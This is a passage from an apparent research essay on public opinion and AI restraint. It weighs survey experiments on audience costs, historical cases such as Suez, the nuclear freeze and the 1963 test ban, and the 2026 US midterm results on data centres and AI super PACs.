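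Part of the difference probably comes from the alternatives offered, since few people want AI developed carelessly but many like innovation. Respondents in the experiment also had other features to consider, and some may have cared more about who would make the rules. Inattention could have reduced the lead too, because people who click at random push any result towards 50 to 50. About 44 percent of the Americans failed a question that tested whether they were reading the instructions. But across the seven countries, people who passed had only slightly stronger preferences, so inattention doesn't seem to explain much.

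The 29-point lead is probably the closer measure of the policy gap, because respondents had to weigh safety against another attractive goal, though neither figure measures the gap directly. Even this lead may be too high. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and a safety purpose raised the average rating by only 0.2 points. The researchers' estimates imply average ratings of about 4.8 for the most popular combination of features and 4.5 for the least popular, both on the supportive side of the midpoint. People can consistently choose one policy over another without minding much which they get. Voters judging a president see only the policy the president adopted, so their approval may differ less between policies than their choices do.

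If the break-even point is 22 points, as in the military experiments, a president facing a policy gap of 29 could abandon a leadership pledge without explanation and gain about 7 points. The range around that break-even point is 16 to 30, and at the top of that range the president would lose slightly. A policy gap of 60 would imply a gain of nearly 40 points, which is hard to believe because party loyalty has so much influence on presidential approval. An American president seems more likely to end up fairly close to breaking even, with the result depending on the reason given and on how voters saw the alternative.

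### Reminding people about China

A president who limited American AI would face constant warnings about China, and those warnings might shrink the policy gap. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) made an early attempt to test such arguments in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

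Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinion. It led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The call to stay ahead of China and the article quoting Hawking had little effect. Hawking's warning was much the same as Musk's, so the drop could be partly due to Musk himself or to chance.

The experiment also couldn't show how hearing about a race affects people, because everyone had already heard about it. Respondents mostly saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before ChatGPT and before Musk became such a partisan figure.

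There is little newer evidence. America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, asked Americans about the pace of AI before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent. Some respondents may have guessed that the pollsters expected them to change their answer, and the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. The group also found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. A president who negotiated a joint slowdown would therefore have to persuade people that China was complying.

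Rivalry can make people want to restrict another country's technology without making them want to speed up their own. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology, varying how advanced it was and who owned it. Support averaged 3.5 for advanced American technology and 2.6 for advanced technology owned by a competitor country. Support was no higher for advanced American technology than for average American technology. The sample was small and the question didn't cover developing technology, but the result gives no sign that Americans value having the most advanced technology for its own sake. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people both to reject foreign AI and to support their own country's. If so, warnings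 about China could make voters more protective of American AI companies.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which reminders of technological rivalry with the United States made people in China more willing to share their data. Chinese leaders who wanted to press ahead with AI might hope to win acceptance of other sacrifices in the same way, although sharing data is quite different from accepting the risks of a powerful new model.

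Talking about conflict might also make cooperation seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people, in which a scenario about an AI-driven national conflict raised their estimate of the chance of a mutual US-China pause from 13 to 19 percent. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, and people who expect a pause may not support one.

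People's general view of AI may matter more than their view of rival countries. In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, hawks supported military AI more than doves did, but seeing AI as beneficial predicted support more strongly. The survey shows only which attitudes go together. Researchers could better test the China argument by mentioning Chinese competition to a random subset of Americans, then asking everyone in the study about slowing American AI.

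### From opinion to action

People can change their view of AI without changing their view of AI policy much. In a 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave some respondents a short text about AI's environmental costs (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). The text lowered their expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. The effects were almost the same whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, which is mildly discouraging for a president who hopes expert backing will make restraint popular.

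Getting people to act is even harder. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read one of three versions of a statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced version combined the two. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether respondents would sign a petition on Change.org.

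Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

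Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI shifts people's policy views but makes them less willing to mobilise, which could help explain why parties had avoided the issue. That conclusion is broader than the results, because the pessimistic politician's statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. A leader who chose restraint would probably sound most like that politician, so warning about AI seems to win agreement without gaining or losing activists. The statements were about jobs, though, and a warning about dangerous models might have had a different effect.

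The changes in opinion didn't last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no difference in policy views between the groups. Only about 3 percent of the original sample had signed a petition. A president could expect a speech about AI to change opinion briefly, but would probably need repeated news coverage or events to keep voters interested.

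The choice of argument could help. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages with 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) had the least in every demographic group. Existential risk is the most direct reason to limit frontier models, but it is apparently the least motivating. People worried about jobs or children might reasonably ask for worker protection or age limits instead. The ranking also doesn't show that even the best message would work better than no message, and Battiston and colleagues' results suggest that it might not.

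### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when a leader pledges to lead in AI and then holds back. Existing experiments cover either AI policy or broken commitments, but not both. Combining their results to estimate a 7-point gain assumes that voters would treat an AI pledge much like a threat to send troops, which nobody has checked.

Researchers could check it by describing a future American president and randomly varying three parts of the story.

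| Part of the story | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pledge | None, or a promise to have the world's most powerful AI |
| Recent event | None, or a serious accident involving AI |
| Decision | No new limits, a halt to training more powerful models until tests show they are safe, or the same halt agreed with China |

Together these make 12 groups. The pledge could use President Trump's declaration, quoted by Pew Research Center, that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". This is more specific than promising "dominance", so respondents could more easily see that a unilateral halt puts the pledge at risk. The researchers should vary the fictional president's party but not name a real politician, because views of a real president could overwhelm the other effects.

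Some groups should read about the accident even when the president presses ahead or has made no pledge. In the scenarios Levy and colleagues used, only presidents who changed course received new information, so the results don't show whether it excused the broken promise or made the new policy look better. An AI accident could do either. If it raised approval for restraint equally with and without a pledge, it would have made the policy more popular. A larger increase after a pledge would suggest that it had also excused the broken pledge.

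With about 800 people in each group, or 9,600 in total, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point difference in approval between two groups. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more people than that, as did Battiston and colleagues. Levy and colleagues had about 370 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Estimating the inconsistency penalty requires comparing four groups at once, so the researchers would have to combine the versions with and without an accident to detect a penalty of about 7 points.

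The main outcome would be approval of the president. To show whether AI affected their vote, respondents should also choose between the president and a challenger. The challenger's party and positions on other issues, such as the cost of living, should vary at random. Questions about the president's competence and the country's credibility would help explain any penalty. Half the respondents should read the pledge several weeks before the decision, to allow for forgetting. Some of them should then see an opposition politician quote the pledge back at the president. A final survey a month later would show whether the effects lasted.

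The results would support a reverse audience cost only if the president who made the pledge and then held back had clearly higher approval than the one who made it and pressed ahead. If the president who pressed ahead did better, a leader who had already made the pledge would lose support by choosing restraint. If the groups with no pledge also disapproved of restraint, the policy itself would be unpopular, but if they approved of it, the broken promise would be the more likely cause of the loss.

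A large enough study could also show that the difference was close to zero. Leaders would then have little to gain or lose with voters by keeping the pledge. The same would be broadly true if restraint raised approval but didn't change which candidate people chose. If the president gained only when China joined the halt, voters would be rewarding the agreement more than the restraint, and a leader who slowed American AI alone could not count on their support.

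## The historical record of leaders who backed down or accepted limits

Governments have backed down from public commitments many times, and some have accepted limits on technologies they had promised to lead in. Their experience is the closest we have to a real test of how voters would treat a president who held back on AI.

### Three crises after 1945

Snyder and Borghard focused on the crises where audience costs should have been easiest to find. Even there, they appeared only as a secondary factor, and only in a few cases where the public was hawkish before the leader made any threat.

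The Suez crisis of 1956 is a clear example of leaders escaping punishment for backing down. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it 12 hours to let their troops occupy positions there. Egypt refused, the two countries attacked, and within days American financial pressure on Britain forced them to stop. In September the British public had opposed an ultimatum by 49 percent to 34. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and the party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

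This looks much like a reverse audience cost, since the British hadn't wanted the ultimatum and seemed content to see it abandoned. But we can't know how popular Eden would have been if he had fought on. In December, 49 percent of the British said the attack had been right and 53 percent said the ceasefire had been right, so some people apparently approved of both. Suez is also only a partial guide to AI, because the British had opposed the ultimatum, whereas many Americans want their country to lead.

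The Iran hostage crisis did hurt President Jimmy Carter politically, though apparently not because he broke his word. His approval rose from 32 to 61 percent in the month after Iranian students seized American diplomats in November 1979. By January, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. Carter threatened military action only in April, then launched a rescue mission that failed. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions fell short of his threats. People wanted the hostages home and disliked their country looking helpless. A Chinese AI breakthrough during an American pause could make a president look weak in the same way, with or without a pledge to lead. Even so, only 8 percent of voters in 1980 said the hostages had been the main influence on their choice.

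President Kennedy worried about the warning he had given before the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 he said "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. In October, after photographs showed that it was doing so, Kennedy told advisers he should have said "we don't care". But he had issued the warning under pressure from Republicans, and 70 percent of the public already wanted tougher action against Cuba. Snyder and Borghard conclude that any audience cost grew out of these hawkish views. By that reasoning, a president would have less to fear from dropping an AI pledge if voters had never demanded it.

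Kennedy could also make a concession in secret, which an AI agreement probably wouldn't allow. He promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and kept the promise secret mainly to avoid alarming allies. A president could hardly keep limits on private AI companies secret from those companies.

### Why the archives can't settle the question

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises from the 1870s to the 1960s. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, summarises Trachtenberg's argument that democratic leaders avoid commitments they can't easily back out of, that opponents take little notice when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replies that leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments if breaking them carried no penalty.

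One of Trachtenberg's own cases supports the reply. In 1911 Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. The government then accepted a settlement that many Germans considered humiliating, and it suffered serious political damage at home. A government that campaigned too successfully for AI dominance could trap itself in the same way by persuading voters to want something they had cared little about.

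Kennedy's promises to defend South Vietnam were more open-ended, and so more like a leadership pledge. In *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), Trachtenberg examines whether those promises had trapped him. Noam Chomsky had argued that a president who planned to withdraw would never have made withdrawal harder by talking so much about victory. Trachtenberg finds a wide gap between Kennedy's public and private views. Kennedy said on television in 1963 that he believed in the domino theory, which held that neighbouring countries would fall to communism after South Vietnam, but two years earlier he had privately told a journalist that he doubted it. His brother Robert later said that Kennedy had been determined not to send combat troops and would have arranged for a coalition government in Saigon to ask the Americans to leave.

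Trachtenberg concludes that Kennedy did not feel bound to escalate the war in Vietnam. This is evidence about what a president believed he could do, but we can learn little from it about how voters would have responded, because Kennedy died before he had to choose. His aide Kenneth O'Donnell claimed that Kennedy meant to withdraw only after the 1964 election, which would suggest that he feared voters, but most historians give the story little weight.

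Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that case studies can settle the matter, because the selection effect hides some of the evidence and a leader who hoped to use public anger as leverage would be unlikely to write the plan down. A lack of documents therefore proves little. On the selection effect, Snyder and Borghard respond that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and the consequences are then visible.

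The cases in which presidents backed down probably make retreat look safer than it is, because presidents who expected severe punishment for backing down may have carried on instead. The evidence on AI will have the same bias if only governments with little to lose choose restraint.

### Estimating the cost from how countries behave

Statistical modelling can include the leaders who never backed down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs for 125 countries from their behaviour in military disputes. In their model, two countries choose each month between peace, a threat and an attack, and each considers the other's likely future choices. A country incurs an audience cost if it backs down before its opponent does. The researchers calculated which costs would best explain the behaviour of 179 pairs of countries between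 1993 and 2007.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's method allowed for a country to benefit from backing down, but every estimate was a penalty. On the model's scale, the penalty averaged 17 in the more democratic countries that directly elected their leader and had no foreign rival. It averaged 12 in autocracies with legal provisions for removing a leader, such as China, and 8 in autocracies without them. Democracies with rivals, including the United States, had penalties roughly similar to those in China's group. They suggest that voters may give leaders more leeway in disputes with a rival. If that applied to technology, competition with China might make it easier for an American president to change course on AI, which is the opposite of what most politicians seem to assume.

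The result is only a correlation, though, and the researchers offer other explanations for some countries. South Korea's low penalty, for instance, might reflect its dependence on American military support. Their estimates can't be converted into points of presidential approval, so they don't help check the 22-point penalty from the survey experiments. The model also applies a penalty when a country gives way whether or not its leader had promised to stand firm, so it measures something broader than a penalty for inconsistency.

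The model's results also complicate the selection argument. In 81 percent of the relationships between countries, a higher audience cost made a country more likely to start a dispute, because its opponent would expect it to stand firm and so would be more willing to concede. Leaders who want something from a rival may therefore sometimes seek out commitments that would be damaging to break.

### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's change of course

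The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s comes closer than military threats, or models of them, to showing how voters treat a leader who limits a technology. The campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks that both complied. President Reagan had won office in 1980 on a Republican platform that promised military superiority, so the freeze's supporters were asking him to give up something very like a leadership pledge.

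More than 70 percent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze in national polls in 1982 and 1983, according to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an activist's account of the campaign. In November 1982, after hearing arguments from both sides, voters approved freeze measures in eight states, the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60 percent to 40 (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). Arizona voters rejected one. Wisconsin had already approved a similar measure in September. According to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, 30 percent of American voters considered a freeze measure that year.

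Voters gave up very little by supporting these nuclear freeze measures. The state's *Proposition Summary* (1982) explains that California's measure required the governor to write to the president and other officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. It passed by only 52.3 percent to 47.7. The campaign therefore showed broad support for a mutual, verified halt, but not for a unilateral one.

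Reagan refused, arguing that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and remove Moscow's incentive to accept cuts. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, supported a freeze, but Reagan won every state except Minnesota, including all nine that had voted for a freeze two years earlier. The table shows the vote percentages in three of those nine states. The freeze results for Wisconsin and New Jersey come from Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)* and *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*.

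| State | For a freeze, 1982 | For Reagan, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 76 | 54 |
| New Jersey | 66 | 60 |
| California | 52 | 58 |

If the same people had voted both times, at least 30 percent of voters in Wisconsin, 26 percent in New Jersey and 10 percent in California would have supported both the freeze and the president who refused it. The electorates weren't identical, especially in Wisconsin, which held its freeze vote at a September primary, but the overlap must have been large.

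The economy was growing quickly in 1984, and most voters had reasons other than the nuclear freeze to choose a president. Reagan had also made it harder to portray him as an enemy of arms control. He had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and in January 1984 he made a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. A president who opposed slowing AI could probably win the same way, with a different safety plan and a strong economy. Reagan never accepted a freeze, so the election doesn't show that accepting one would have hurt him.

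Reagan did accept limits in his second term. In December 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Some conservatives accused him of betraying his principles, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and his vice president, George H. W. Bush, won the next election. Any penalty for inconsistency was too small to see. Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably helped, which would be consistent with the survey experiments.

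Historians disagree about whether public pressure changed Reagan's policy. Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Beth Fischer dates the change to January 1984 and emphasises Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

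The freeze campaign peaked four years before the treaty, which is a reason not to give it most of the credit. By 1987 Reagan could not run again. But he had first offered to give up the missiles in 1981, while huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against their deployment. Public pressure probably helped produce that offer, and Gorbachev made it possible to turn it into a treaty. A popular campaign to slow AI might likewise achieve little until China had a leader willing to agree.

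### The test ban treaty of 1963

The test ban treaty is a better example of a president choosing restraint and then persuading the country to accept it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963, agreeing to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on closing a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Critics of the treaty, including the physicist Edward Teller, warned that it would prevent the United States from catching up in areas where Soviet tests had given Moscow a lead.

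At first, letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty. Kennedy defended it on television and encouraged a citizens' committee that organised advertising and enlisted business, religious and scientific leaders. Polls found unqualified support for a test ban from about half of Americans in early July and about four-fifths by September. Support probably rose partly because people could see that the Soviet Union had signed. The public also had an immediate reason to care, because parents had read that radioactive fallout was reaching their children's milk.

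Kennedy needed two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, and he made concessions to win them rather than relying on public opinion. The military chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy accepted them and confirmed this in a letter to the Senate's party leaders. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, then backed the treaty, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

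Winning that support meant accepting a much weaker limit. The United States carried out more nuclear tests underground after the treaty than it had carried out in total before it. An AI agreement could be weakened in the same way if a president won over security officials by exempting military systems or promising more money for research. The public might still regard the agreement as a success, since even the weakened treaty removed the danger that had worried people most.

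It is hard to tell whether the treaty gained Kennedy any votes. His approval fell from about 70 percent early in the year to below 60 in the autumn, largely because white Southerners opposed his civil rights policy, and he was assassinated in November. The following year, Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran a television advertisement attacking his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, for voting against the treaty. The campaign evidently thought that opposing restraint could hurt a candidate. Johnson won by a landslide, but he had many other advantages.

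The treaty was also easier to verify than most AI agreements would be. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Each government could detect most atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, so a president would have a harder time convincing senators that China was complying.

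### The supersonic airliner

The United States has also abandoned a technological race without an agreement from its rivals. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner better than any other country's. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union later built a supersonic airliner too. President Nixon renewed the commitment in 1969, saying he wanted America to keep leading the world in air transport.

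By then many people objected to sonic booms, possible damage to the atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop funding the aircraft, and the Senate followed, 51 to 46. Boeing, which was building the prototypes, cut thousands of jobs around Seattle.

Voters did not obviously punish the members of Congress who cancelled Boeing's supersonic airliner. Senator William Proxmire, who had led the opposition, won re-election easily in 1976, but he represented Wisconsin, where few people depended on the project for work. Nixon carried Washington state, Boeing's home, on his way to winning 49 states in 1972. But he had fought to save the project, so his victory doesn't show that voters would have forgiven him for cancelling it. Responsibility was also spread across hundreds of legislators, and by the next election most voters had little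 reason to think about an aircraft that had never flown.

A president who paused frontier AI would be much easier to blame than those who gave up the American supersonic airliner, and many more businesses and investors would have something to lose. Foreign competitors might also do better than Concorde, which only the British and French national airlines bought. Americans never had much reason to regret giving up their airliner, but they might regret an AI pause if another country's models brought it great wealth or military power.

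## AI in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 elections gave Americans their first real chance to vote on AI. The results can show whether politicians close to the AI industry lost votes and whether politicians who wanted limits gained any. They can't directly show whether voters would reward a president who promised to dominate AI and then held back, because no such president was running.

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, as Franzen reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). This complicates almost all the evidence from the elections. The Trump administration had tied its economic plans to AI, so people worried about the technology had a reason to vote Democratic, but so did people angry about prices or the war with Iran.

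### What people said they would do

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had already warned against stopping states from regulating AI, published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an experiment in the survey. Each respondent considered a candidate for Congress in their own district, who was randomly assigned a party (Democratic or Republican) and one of three positions. Respondents then said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

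| The candidate's position | How people said it would affect their vote |
|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harm to children | Helped candidates of both parties |
| Stop states from regulating AI | Hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, among voters of both parties |
| Speed up permits for power plants that serve data centres | Hurt candidates among Democratic voters, with mixed results among Republicans |

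Toscano and Stone conclude that no "pro-AI" position wins votes. But the only clear reward in their experiment was for protecting children, and a company could accept liability for harm to children and still train more powerful models. In the same survey, 35 percent of people agreed and 21 percent disagreed with an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, urging the country to do everything it could to help its companies win and to cut red tape. Because the quotation is close to the administration's leadership pledge, this result is a reason to doubt that the pledge itself is unpopular.

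In a January 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks are so large. The question gave voters a reason to prefer that candidate, which probably raised the number. The figure comes from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, which campaigns for such a crackdown.

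Answers like these nearly always overstate how much people's votes would change. Respondents learn one fact about a candidate and nothing about the candidate's character or positions on taxes and abortion. Real voters may never hear the candidate's position on AI, or may care more about something else. It is also easy to say "less likely" in a survey, whereas a Republican who acts on that answer has to vote for a Democrat or stay at home.

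Many people who say "more likely" had already made up their minds, too. If a promise to regulate AI makes a Democrat keener on a Democratic candidate they were going to vote for anyway, the candidate's survey score rises but the candidate gains no votes. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt". Their experiment assigned the positions at random, so it is good evidence that liability for harm to children is more popular than blocking state laws, but poor evidence of how many votes either position would change.

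### Forty of forty-one

Local ballot measures on data centres let some voters act on their views without voting against their party. On 3 November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 of these contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures limiting data centres or expressing opposition to them. Five were full bans, three of them in Ohio, and 12 were partial bans. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction.

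The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. The requirement also covered other projects, so its defeat may not mean that voters supported data centres.

These contests took place where data centres were already controversial. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that some of the measures responded to specific projects already under way. The rest of the country might have voted less lopsidedly, though probably not in favour of data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community.

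Yet hardly anyone named AI as the reason for their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked people what had driven their votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The same respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

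The two results measure different things. A ballot measure asks about a single issue, so voters can express even a mild preference without giving up anything else they want. In a congressional election, people choose between two candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and AI affects their choice only if it outweighs the others. Voters can therefore oppose data centres almost everywhere they are on the ballot and still elect their representatives mainly for other reasons. Similarly, Reagan won re-election in 1984 in states that had voted for a nuclear freeze two years earlier.

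Other polls seem to contradict Cygnal's, but a voter can call several issues a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

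Cygnal's 1 percent probably understates AI's total influence, because AI can affect a vote through other issues. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Someone who thinks technology companies have bought the government may answer "corruption". The 56 percent is probably too high, because it includes people who would have voted the same way if AI had never come up. Neither figure measures how many votes AI changed.

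### What voters wanted to stop

Voters can oppose a local data centre without supporting slower frontier development. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. People could have the same complaints about a steelworks. A company that loses a site in one town can also look for another elsewhere and train the same model there.

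Some of the measures only set conditions. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, passed one that put financial and operational constraints on large data centre companies seeking tax breaks. A resident could support it and still want America to build the most powerful AI in the world, as long as the data centres were built elsewhere. Someone who feared frontier AI might also welcome a local data centre for its tax revenue and hope that the federal government would regulate the AI systems run there.

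Fear of AI seems to have contributed to the opposition to data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, although he considered the worries about water and electricity reasonable. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters complain more about the world changing too fast for them to control than about anything specific that AI had done.

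That last complaint is closer to a wish for restraint, but a president would still have to persuade these voters that limiting a few companies' training runs would help them. If enough towns refused data centres, the shortage of sites could slow frontier development even if nobody had voted for a slowdown. The president would also not have to break a leadership pledge, because mayors and local voters would have made the decision.

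### The primaries

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence who would write AI law. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported both Democrats and Republicans.

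The biggest fight between the super PACs Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second.

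Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). After winning with 39 percent of the vote, he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026). Voters who cared only about regulating AI had little reason to prefer one candidate to the other, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about whether voters wanted regulation.

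The attack on Bores may have backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin isn't neutral, and $15 million of advertising in support of Bores presumably also helped. But the spending against Bores clearly didn't make Bores's position on AI unacceptable to voters, and Leading the Future didn't celebrate the loss when Axios asked about it.

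Two Republican races in Utah the same day gave conflicting evidence. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, campaigned against the AI industry's political money and won a race for the state Senate. His win gives a little support to the Institute for Family Studies' prediction that Republicans in Utah and some other states could safely defy the industry. In a congressional primary, however, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over Stratos, a huge proposed data centre, and lost. Moore hadn't opposed the project but had called for local communities to have a say over water and other resources.

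Both networks have mostly backed winners. A CNBC report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. Leading the Future favors light regulation and Public First favors strict regulation, so the success of both suggests that AI did not decide these contests.

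Much of the advertising gave voters no chance to endorse either. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that most of the super PACs' advertisements didn't discuss AI. One from Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology only to say that Gober supported investment that would help "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). The group apparently thought rivalry with China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than AI would, which fits the polls showing that Republicans care more about American leadership.

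### Why a winning record proves little

A super PAC can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

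White's *Election results* reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the $134 million they spent on those primaries went to the winning side, because they lost some of the most expensive contests.

The same caution applies to groups that want regulation. Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six of the races it spent on. A group that backed six candidates who each had a 90 percent chance of winning would win all six races slightly more than half the time, even if its advertising had no effect.

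Competitive races are more informative. The table shows five of the candidates in Sataua's tally, with vote shares in percent. Flint's shares come from an incomplete count.

| Race | Candidate | Main AI backer | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7 to 51.1 |
| Montana's 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7 to 51.5 |
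| Florida's 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5 to 46.4 |
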